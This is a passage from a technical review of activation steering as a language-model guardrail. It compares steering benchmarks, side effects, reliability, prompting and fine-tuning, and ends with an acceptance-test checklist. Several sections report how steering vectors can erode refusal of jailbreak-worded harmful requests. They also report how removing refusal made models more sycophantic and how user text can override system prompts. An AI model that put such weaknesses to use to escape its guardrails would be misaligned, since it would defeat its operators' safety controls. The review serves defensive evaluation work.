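
Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which weaker steering changed behavior while preserving capability, and stronger steering reduced capability more and more. The choice of features may also matter. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), better feature labels mostly closed the gap between feature steering and prompting in how well the output expressed a concept. The large losses are good evidence against Auto Steer's default settings, but weaker evidence against feature steering in general. They do resemble the losses O'Brien and colleagues found on Phi-3 Mini, where the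 clamp was also strong.

### A measure of entanglement

Siu and colleagues built the SteeringSafety benchmark to measure changes in behavior as well as capability. Its 18 datasets fall into nine groups, which they call perspectives: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviors, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgment. They steer a model to change one perspective and then test it on all the others. The main tests apply five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

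Their entanglement score is the root mean square of the changes:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the set of datasets outside the steered perspective, and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Suppose steering against bias changes four other scores by +2, −2, 0 and −10 points. The mean of the squared changes is 27, and the entanglement is its square root, about 5.2 points. The plain average is only −2.5 because gains and losses partly cancel.

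Squaring gives the single large change most of the weight, which is sensible for a safety check. But a gain of 10 points would raise the score as much as a loss of 10, so a builder needs to see each change with its sign to know whether steering made the model worse.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining room for improvement that steering gains:

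$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{y^{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y}$$

averaged over the datasets in the steered perspective. A rise from 90% to 92% counts as 20%, while a rise from 50% to 52% counts as 4%. With an entanglement of 5.2 points, the ratios would be about 3.8 and 0.8, although both models improved by two points. This helps explain an odd result for bias. No method achieved an effectiveness above 20%, yet one that adds principal components over many layers had ratios above 7 on Gemma and Qwen. The steering did little to reduce bias, but it changed even less elsewhere.

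### Which behaviors changed most

Social behaviors and moral or political judgments changed the most, whichever perspective the researchers steered. The social tests cover flattery, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Entanglement in both the social and the moral or political areas exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on Gemma and Qwen, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Across all the steering they tried, the largest fall in any social behavior was 76%.

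Hallucination steering had mixed results. When it worked, it usually had few side effects, but it had large ones when the aim was to stop the model from contradicting a text in its prompt. This made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones, and both models' scores on demographic stereotyping fluctuated widely. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering shifted political opinions by anywhere from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

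The side effects depended on the steering method too. Siu and colleagues also steered Llama against unsupported claims, the other kind of hallucination. Adding a principal component and adding a difference of means both reduced these claims, but the model contradicted its source text less often with the first method and more often with the second. A builder who measured only unsupported claims would have missed this difference.

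Bias steering changed the hallucination rates of Gemma and Qwen unpredictably. With a gate, steering Qwen to give fewer stereotyped answers could also make it agree more often with toxic statements about demographic groups. A single "bias" score would have averaged these two changes.

Siu and colleagues' result for reasoning comes from a limited test. They generated only 64 tokens per answer, required the model to respond without reasoning first, and used a KL-divergence filter that had already removed the most disruptive settings. Sprejer and colleagues steered their models much more strongly and had them write out their reasoning, and the models lost 12 to 18 points. The two studies are compatible if mild steering does little harm to short answers and strong steering damages longer ones.

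SteeringSafety has no results for steering toward refusal. Such steering is indiscriminate, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts, so there was almost no room for improvement. The benchmark covers the removal of refusal, which made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Adding refusal does not necessarily have the opposite effects.

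### What gating does to side effects

Siu and colleagues also compared a gate like CAST's with always-on steering, with and without their filter.

Gated steering was as effective as unfiltered steering at removing refusal, and its entanglement was close to that of filtered steering. It was usually the most effective of the three settings at reducing hallucination, and added only a little entanglement. With a gate, removing the mean-difference direction cut one kind of hallucination on Gemma by 54.5%.

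The gate did worse on bias because bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary Alpaca instructions used to calibrate it. Many are ordinary multiple-choice questions about people, so their topic and tone give little indication of bias. As a result, the gate turned steering on too often.

Gating also failed to prevent side effects when Llama was steered away from contradicting its source text. The model still became more willing to answer harmful requests, agreed more with toxic statements and did worse on moral judgments.

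A gate can lower measured entanglement without making the steering vector more precise. Suppose always-on steering lowers a test score by 20 points, and a gate opens on 10% of the test prompts. If steering affects all the prompts about equally, the score falls by only 2 points, but a user whose prompt opens the gate still gets the full side effect. This may not matter much for a refusal guardrail, since the model is supposed to decline those requests anyway, but it matters more for toxicity steering, where the user still needs a useful answer. Builders should therefore measure side effects separately on the prompts that open the gate.

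### Mapping and forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined 67 behaviors, from asking clarifying questions to refusing strictly. They made a difference-of-means vector for each behavior and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they targeted, which left 52 for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

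They first found the range of strengths over which each vector left the text readable. Text counted as readable if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and a measure of unique content stayed above a minimum, set to guard against repetition.

The models then answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The average slope, $M_{ij}$, measures how steering behavior $i$ changes behavior $j$. Multiplying it by the width $w_i$ of the strength range gives the total change:

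$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

If the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the score rises by 10 points per unit of strength, the score changes by $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$ points. Ong and colleagues call the values of $M_{ij}$ for all pairs the cross-effect matrix.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range from negative to positive strength, so an operator who steers in only one direction should expect about half as much. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

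Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, a vector for explaining policies clearly when declining a request raised unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points. A guardrail designer who wants clearer explanations could also get a much chattier model.

Similarity between steering vectors predicted their side effects poorly. The cosine between two vectors explained about 6% of the variation in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several refined versions of this measure reached 23%, but the researchers picked the best version for each model after seeing the results.

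Cosine similarity between steering vectors cannot fully predict side effects, partly because steering toward behavior A can affect B differently than steering toward B affects A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Since $\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i)$, no formula based only on the cosine can predict both effects correctly in such cases.

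Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered and affected behaviors differently:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The operator wants to add the vector $v_i$. The matrix $W$ estimates how a change at the steered layer affects activations a few layers later, and $r_j$ is a linear probe that detects behavior $j$ there. Both $W$ and $r_j$ are estimated from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers, compared with about 128,000 steered answers for each measured matrix.

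In two dimensions, let the steering vector for behavior $i$ be $v_i = (1,0)$ and the probe for behavior $j$ be $r_j = (1,2)$. Their dot product is 1, which suggests that steering with $v_i$ will increase behavior $j$. But if the later layers turn $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$, the dot product becomes $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and behavior $j$ should decrease. Predicting how steering behavior $j$ affects behavior $i$ requires a different vector and probe, so that prediction can have a different sign.

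For vectors not used in the fitting, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect forecast would have reached only about 0.83 to 0.91. These figures cover only the behaviors that the probes recognized well. With all 67 behaviors included, the forecast's correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

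For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own top 10%, and the difference between it and the forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast more clearly beats the cosine at ranking whole sets of side effects, and it also covers behaviors with no working steering vector. It can help a builder decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

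The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings agreed closely enough to meet the researchers' standard for only four.

### Vectors for other traits can weaken refusal

Steering can change how a model already handles harmful requests, which is the most worrying side effect for a guardrail. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When harmful requests were worded plainly, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When they were worded to get around safety training, the share fell by as much as 50 points or rose by as much as 57, depending on the trait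 and the model.

Steering vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction generally led to more unsafe answers, and those that pointed partly along it led to fewer. In the test with the clearest effects, the correlation between overlap with the refusal direction and the change in unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the models, and close to zero on the smallest. The correlations on the five models are strong, but the published p-values imply only about nine vectors per model.

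The same overlap affected harmless requests. On Qwen models, a vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply increased wrong refusals, while one pointing the opposite way reduced them.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the effect. With $\hat{r}$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they removed the overlapping part of each vector before adding it:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

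For $\hat{r} = (0,1)$ and $v = (3,-4)$, this gives $(3,0)$. Correcting the vectors shrank the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap is not the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part. Either could be true, and in both cases this correction does not make a vector safe.

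Ong and colleagues found no such relationship. The correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was slightly negative, but it should be strongly positive if Li and colleagues' explanation is right. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B, so different models can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. The prompts may explain it. Li and colleagues used harmful requests, many of them worded to defeat refusal, while Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, most of which gave the model little reason to refuse. The teams also derived their vectors from different kinds of examples.

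There is good reason to suspect a steering vector that overlaps heavily with the refusal direction, but a small overlap is not evidence that the vector is safe. An operator who adds a vector for tone or style to a model with a guardrail should therefore repeat the refusal tests with both the vector and the guardrail active.

### Superposition as a possible cause

Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement comes from superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

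In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other. Three concepts could be represented by directions 120 degrees apart, each with a cosine of −0.5 to the other two. Adding 1 unit of the first concept then removes half a unit of each of the others.

In a real model, the overlaps could be far smaller. If $n$ directions share $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

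$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a typical cosine of only about 0.015. Superposition alone would therefore cause many tiny side effects. The large ones that these studies report would need an additional cause, such as related concepts having similar directions or later layers amplifying small overlaps.

The evidence is mixed. If overlap at the steered layer were the only cause, the cosine between vectors should predict side effects much better than Ong and colleagues found, and removing the overlap with refusal should help more than Li and colleagues found. These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but they don't rule out interference that arises in later layers.

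If sparse autoencoders separate overlapping concepts, steering with sparser features might cause fewer side effects. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one trained with a penalty that does not favor sparsity. Steering with the sparse version moved the model's representations less relative to non-target classes. This result supports the hypothesis, but it is about distances between representations, not the text a user sees. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 autoencoders of varying sparsity at one layer of a model and found no consistent link between sparsity and the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

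Two simpler explanations could also account for much of the entanglement. The contrasting examples may differ in more than the intended behavior, so the vector captures those other differences too. The behaviors may also occur together in text regardless of how the model represents them, since an answer that explains more will usually contain more examples.

To test directly whether superposition causes a particular side effect, researchers could identify the overlapping components responsible, remove them from the vector and check whether the side effect disappears while the intended change remains. Prompting provides an easier comparison. If an instruction to explain more also makes the model volunteer suggestions about as much as the vector does, the two behaviors are probably connected in a way that removing overlapping components from the vector would not fix.

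## Reliability compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can work well on average but fail on many inputs. Even one that works on nearly every input can do worse than a sentence in the system prompt. Reliability tests measure how much a vector's effect varies between inputs, prompts and models. Other benchmarks compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, but usually on tasks other than refusal.

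### Inputs that a vector pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas, with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question has two options, and only one of them shows the target behavior. The model's preference for that option is

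$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They measured $m$ at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability of that input. If the slope is negative, the vector makes the target behavior less likely.

Suppose that at steering strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the model's preference is −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 on one question and 1, 0.5 and 0 on another. The slopes are 2 and −0.5, which average 0.75, so the vector looks successful even though it shifted the preference the wrong way on the second question.

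Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative slopes for every behavior they tested, meaning that stronger steering made the target behavior less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The answer format explains part of the variation between inputs, since steering worked better for some behaviors when the target option was labeled A and for others when it was labeled B. The labels in the data were already balanced, so balancing them cannot fix the problem. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

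*Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) found datasets harder to steer when the activations of the two contrasting sets of examples overlap. A builder can check for this overlap before generating any text.

Refusal is probably one of the easier behaviors to steer. When Lee and colleagues applied their refusal vector to every prompt, five of seven models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, which could not have happened if the vector had pushed half of the inputs away from refusal. Lee and colleagues also steered many layers, while Tan and colleagues changed only the last token at one layer.

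Even so, a refusal vector can have the wrong effect on some requests. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused fewer harmful prompts with always-on steering than with gated steering. This was probably because the vector turned some existing refusals into answers, or into text so damaged that phrase matching no longer detected a refusal. Comparing only the overall refusal rates before and after steering would hide these cases.

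Tan and colleagues also added instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior. Steering generally had less effect with these instructions, but behaviors that were easy to steer usually remained so. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the instructions was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. The two models also largely agreed on which behaviors were easy to steer, with a correlation of 0.77, so results from one model are a rough guide to another.

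Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback for a guardrail, which operators need most when an unusual prompt has already changed the model's behavior.

### One fixed strength under changed conditions

An operator cannot choose a new strength for every request. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore choose one strength for each steering method on separate calibration data and keep it fixed. The method then has to pass three tests:

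- control, which requires a high enough score on the target behavior, a large enough improvement and consistent results across inputs;
- usefulness, which limits the loss of accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU;
- robustness, which requires the effect to survive changes to the prompt.

(The benchmark's own name for these tests is "gates", but they do not switch steering on or off.)

The summary for refusal covers contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention (ITI) on four models. All eight method-model combinations failed the control test. Contrastive activation addition passed the usefulness test on all four models, while ITI passed it on none.

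The control test is strict, so steering can fail it even if it has an effect. ITI, for example, raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32% to 74% and still failed. A strict test is reasonable for a guardrail, since a model with 74% accuracy chooses the wrong option about a quarter of the time.

The robustness results need more caution. Ding and colleagues divide the average probability of the target option under the changed prompt by the probability under the normal prompt, and judge each method by its worst result. For refusal, the worst result always came from encoding the text so that it no longer read as ordinary language. These are the figures for contrastive addition:

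| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, encoded text | Share retained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | Fail |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Fail |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | Pass |

With encoded text, every model scored close to 0.5, as it would by guessing between two options. The models may have been unable to read the questions, in which case no steering method could have helped. A low starting score also makes it easier to do well on the robustness measure. Gemma passed because steering had raised its score only to 0.58, so the score had less room to fall. A vector that left a model at 0.5 in both conditions would get a perfect robustness score.

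Milder changes, such as a new role or a different prompt template, changed the refusal scores by −0.05 to +0.13, so refusal steering at a fixed strength was fairly stable under ordinary changes of wording. Steering against hallucination was less stable, with drops of up to 0.15. All these tests are multiple-choice, so they measure whether the model picks a refusing option, not whether it writes a refusal.

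### How the model's training changes the result

A steering procedure can also work on one version of a model and fail on another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT added written reasoning before each decision to refuse or answer. ORPO, a form of preference training, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

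The results before steering show how fine-tuning alone performs as a guardrail. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, then the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused. The harmful requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection worded to get around safety training.

| Model | Base | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5%, 6.0% | 47.8%, 59.6% | 45.3%, 42.8% | 21.8%, 34.4% |
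| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1%, 0.4% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 3.4%, 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2%, 17.2% | 35.3%, 62.4% | 36.6%, 24.0% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

Changing a model's weights doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal. Only the reasoning-trained Gemma model became safer without refusing noticeably more safe prompts. The training runs were small, with 20,000 examples or fewer, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B does much better on XSTest.

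The researchers then computed a separate refusal direction for each trained model. The directions differed from those of the base model and from each other, so a vector made before fine-tuning may not suit the model afterward. Steering toward refusal also had very different costs. On Llama, it destroyed performance on a set of 200 MMLU questions:

| Strength | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
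| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped producing usable answers. On Gemma, by contrast, MMLU moved by only a few points even at a strength of 20. (The two scales are not directly comparable.)

The choice of layers also mattered. Steering Gemma at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points in the reasoning-trained version and by 8 in the SFT version. Steering at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal, most of them later in the network, reduced them by only 5.8 and 4.6 points. In the SFT version of Qwen3, the two choices reduced harmful answers by 28.2 and 10.8 points, respectively, but the first choice also sharply lowered MMLU scores.

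The steering tests used 250 harmful prompts, so a gap such as the one between 8 and 4.6 points could easily be due to chance. Refusal results differed between two runs of the same Gemma model on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The differences between model families are much larger than this variation, so an operator who fine-tunes or replaces the model should remake the vector and search again for the layers and strength to use.

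### AxBench and steering that imitates a prompt

Most comparisons with prompting start from AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025. It tests whether a method can bring a given concept into the answer to an ordinary instruction. There are 500 concepts for each model, which come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is the harmonic mean:

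$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2 for both concept and fluency but 1 for relevance scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that leaves out the concept scores 0 even if it is fluent and relevant.

Heyman and Vandeputte compare earlier AxBench scores with those of their own method, prompt steering replacement (PSR):

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
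| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Adding a difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| PSR at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The difference of means, the standard way to make a refusal vector, scored less than a third as much as the prompt.

PSR learns from prompts that work. The builder collects replies that a steering prompt successfully produced, then runs the model on each reply twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Subtracting the two sets of activations shows how the prompt changed each token. Training then fits a steering vector and a strength that reproduce those changes:

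$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is −0.4 at a token, the method adds nothing, and if it is 0.7, the method adds $0.7\alpha v$. PSR is therefore another graded form of steering, but it learns where to steer from a prompt's effects.

PSR beat prompting on AxBench, though it made the 2B model's answers noticeably less relevant. It also beat prompting at giving models a persona when its strength was set so that the text was equally coherent. PSR scored 92.5 out of 100 against 91.5 for prompting on Llama 3.2 3B, 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 83.9 against 71.6 on Qwen2.5 7B.

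On formatting instructions from the IFEval test, the stronger all-layer version of PSR beat prompting on only one of four models. On Gemma 2 9B, it followed 71.9% of the instructions, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector cannot convey. With those instructions excluded, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

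Using a prompt and steering together worked better than either alone. On Mistral 7B, the prompt alone scored 61.8% on the formatting instructions. Adding single-layer PSR raised this to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. On Gemma 2 9B, the combination raised the score from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Operators who already have a system prompt should therefore test steering alongside it, not only as a replacement.

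### SteerScope's wider comparison

AxBench measures two kinds of damage, to relevance and to fluency. SteerScope, the benchmark in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has 15 metrics, 11 of them for side effects. Of the other four, one measures the intended effect, one measures transfer to other languages and two measure dependence on the training data. The benchmark covers 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompt.

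The side effects include losses on MMLU, mathematics and instruction following, as well as changes in social bias, truthfulness, harmful answers and wrongful refusals. To combine them, Yang and colleagues express each change as a share of the metric's range and take the average:

$$d_j = \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 2 for ratings from 0 to 2 and 1 for everything else, and the sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. For example, a loss of 0.484 in relevance counts as 0.242. At the strength with the best AxBench-style score, PSR at all layers had an average side effect of 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model.

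No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompt without also causing more side effects. Some of the figures for the 2B model show this pattern. The first three columns use scales from 0 to 2, and the last gives the share of the improvement in the AxBench-style score that remained in other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retained in other languages |
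|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.92 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.46 |

PSR expressed the concepts most strongly but lost more than four times as much relevance as the prompt. LoRA fell between the two. The difference-of-means method did worse than the prompt in every column.

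Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because an answer with more text about an unrelated concept has less room for the question. The prompt's wording also made a large difference. For the main prompt, a language model wrote separate instructions for each concept. A fixed sentence with the concept's name filled in produced a smaller gain, 0.765, and a larger loss of relevance, 0.304. Comparing steering with a weak prompt can therefore make steering look better than it is.

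The overall finding doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings and checked whether any other method had both a stronger effect and a lower combined side effect than the prompt. No method did under 99.8% of the weightings on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When they drew weightings that concentrated on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%.

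An operator who needs a stronger effect than the prompt can provide may still prefer PSR, despite its greater side effects. The prompt had only one setting, whereas increasing the steering strength could produce a stronger effect, generally with more side effects.

The comparison above may have put steering at a disadvantage. Each steering method used one strength for all concepts, although the useful range varies by concept. Every single-layer method acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and probably later than ideal for some concepts. But Yang and colleagues chose the strengths using the test data, which favors steering because the prompts had no strength to tune.

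Steering that works in English can damage responses more in other languages, which is a risk for multilingual products. The difference of means expressed its concepts almost as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English (0.309 versus 0.314), but the loss of relevance rose from 0.265 to 0.606 and the loss of fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. Measuring only the intended effect would have made the transfer look successful. FLAS, which Jin and colleagues say consistently beats prompting on AxBench, retained only 43% of its improvement in these languages.

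Simpler methods had an advantage when data were scarce. Each method normally had 144 labeled examples per concept. With only a few, the difference of means kept a relatively large share of its full effect, though that full effect was small. PSR and LoRA needed more examples to approach their full effects.

Methods that did well on most side effects did not necessarily do well on wrongful refusals, and the two rankings were sometimes reversed. Wrongful refusals therefore need to be measured separately, even when a method's average score is good.

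### Coarse goals and exact wording

Steering comes closer to prompting when the goal is broad. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. For example, a broad goal is to sound enthusiastic, a more specific one is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray". Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 such goals in personality, sentiment and language style.

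A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the goal, how well it followed instructions and how fluent it was. The averages below are harmonic means of the ratings on Gemma 2 9B, calculated from the published scores for the three areas. The RePS method trains its steering vector on preferred and rejected answers.

| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
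| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Both steering methods matched the prompt for broad goals, but the difference of means had practically no effect when the goal was exact wording. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Xu and colleagues added three pairs of example answers to the prompt, the prompt outperformed steering on those two models even for broad goals.

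The difference-of-means vector did far better here than on AxBench. The two evaluations differ in their goals and in how the steering strength is tuned, so a poor AxBench score does not show that simple vectors are useless.

Steering can push a model toward the broad goal of refusing, but the results suggest that it would be a poor way to make the refusal include a particular helpline number or legal notice. A prompt can specify such details directly, or the operator can add fixed text outside the model.

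### Applying the benchmarks to a guardrail

AxBench, SteerScope and SteerEval are imperfect tests of steering as a guardrail because they mostly test whether a model expresses a concept, whereas a guardrail usually has to stop it from answering. AxBench penalizes steering for making responses less relevant, but this matters much less once a guardrail has correctly flagged a request, because a refusal is supposed to withhold the requested content. Most of the steering in these tests was also applied to every request, and a gate that turned it on only for flagged requests would avoid much of the damage to ordinary ones.

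The results of direct comparisons on guardrail tasks (refusal on Phi-3 Mini, topic confinement and toxicity) are somewhat more favorable to steering, but each comparison used a simple prompt with no reported tuning.

A gate can also control prompting. When a classifier flags a request, the software could insert an instruction to decline, leaving all other requests unchanged. Ordinary requests would then have the same protection as under conditional steering, and the method would need no access to activations if the classifier reads text. A fair comparison would therefore use the same gate for both methods, which none of these three benchmarks does.

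Another argument for steering is that operators can adjust its strength continuously. Yang and colleagues note that prompts have no explicit equivalent. An operator can write a firmer or milder instruction, but cannot easily make it 10% stronger. Continuous control is an advantage when adjusting tone or toxicity.

Adjustable steering strength is less valuable for refusals, because each reply ultimately either answers the request or doesn't. Raising the strength changes how many requests the model refuses, but the operator can already adjust that number with the gate's threshold.

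Heyman and Vandeputte also point out that a user's text can override a system prompt. A user's message cannot edit a steering vector, but Tan and colleagues found that instructions in the message can change how strong the vector's effect is. Testing the particular model would show whether steering resists such instructions better than a prompt does.

The advantage of fine-tuning is that it can teach a model which requests to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues' adapters, for example, learned to separate political manipulation from factual questions on the same subject. With a fixed vector, the model or a gate has to distinguish between such requests. Fine-tuning may be worth the extra work when the policy is stable and the operator has good pairs of permitted and forbidden requests.

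### Reasoning models, agents and long conversations

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steering reduced harmful answers more on a Gemma model trained to reason before answering than on the version with ordinary SFT. The researchers suggest that the reasoning may amplify the vector's effect. On Llama, reasoning training slowed the loss of MMLU accuracy but did not prevent it.

These models learned short justifications for safety decisions, much shorter than the extended reasoning that current models use for mathematics or programming. An always-on vector can disturb more tokens when the reasoning is longer. The collapse of GSM8K scores in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggests this could be a serious problem. An operator should therefore test the complete reasoning and answer at the chosen steering strength.

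O'Brien and colleagues tested conversations of up to ten turns, *ALTSTEER* tested conversations with one earlier exchange, and Lu and colleagues tested persona drift. These tests address different problems, so they do not establish how well a refusal guardrail works after dozens of messages.

Small losses of accuracy from steering would matter more for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, than for single answers, because errors accumulate. If steering spoiled 2% of steps, independently of each other, about 64% of 50-step tasks would contain at least one spoiled step. SteerScope and SteerEval test answers to individual instructions, and FaithSteer-BENCH uses multiple-choice questions. None of them measures whether a steered model can still choose the right tool or write a valid command.

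## Testing a steering guardrail before release and running it

Published benchmarks can help an operator choose a method, but they don't include the product's own policy, users or serving software. The operator therefore needs an acceptance test, with these steps in order:

1. Fix the error rates. Decide what share of barred requests the model may answer, what share of harmless requests it may refuse, and how much fluency and capability it may lose. Limits chosen after the test tend to fit whatever the guardrail achieved.
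2. Hold out test data from sources that played no part in fitting the vector or the gate. A random split of one dataset is too easy. Wang and colleagues' probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from familiar datasets and did far worse on others.
3. Include borderline harmless prompts, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, and report them separately from ordinary requests. A set that helped to fit the guardrail, as OR-Bench did for AdaSteer, can't also test it.
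4. Run the same prompts through the unsteered model and through the model with a good system prompt.
5. Check fluency and capability on complete answers.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the serving software.

### Turning error rates into daily mistakes

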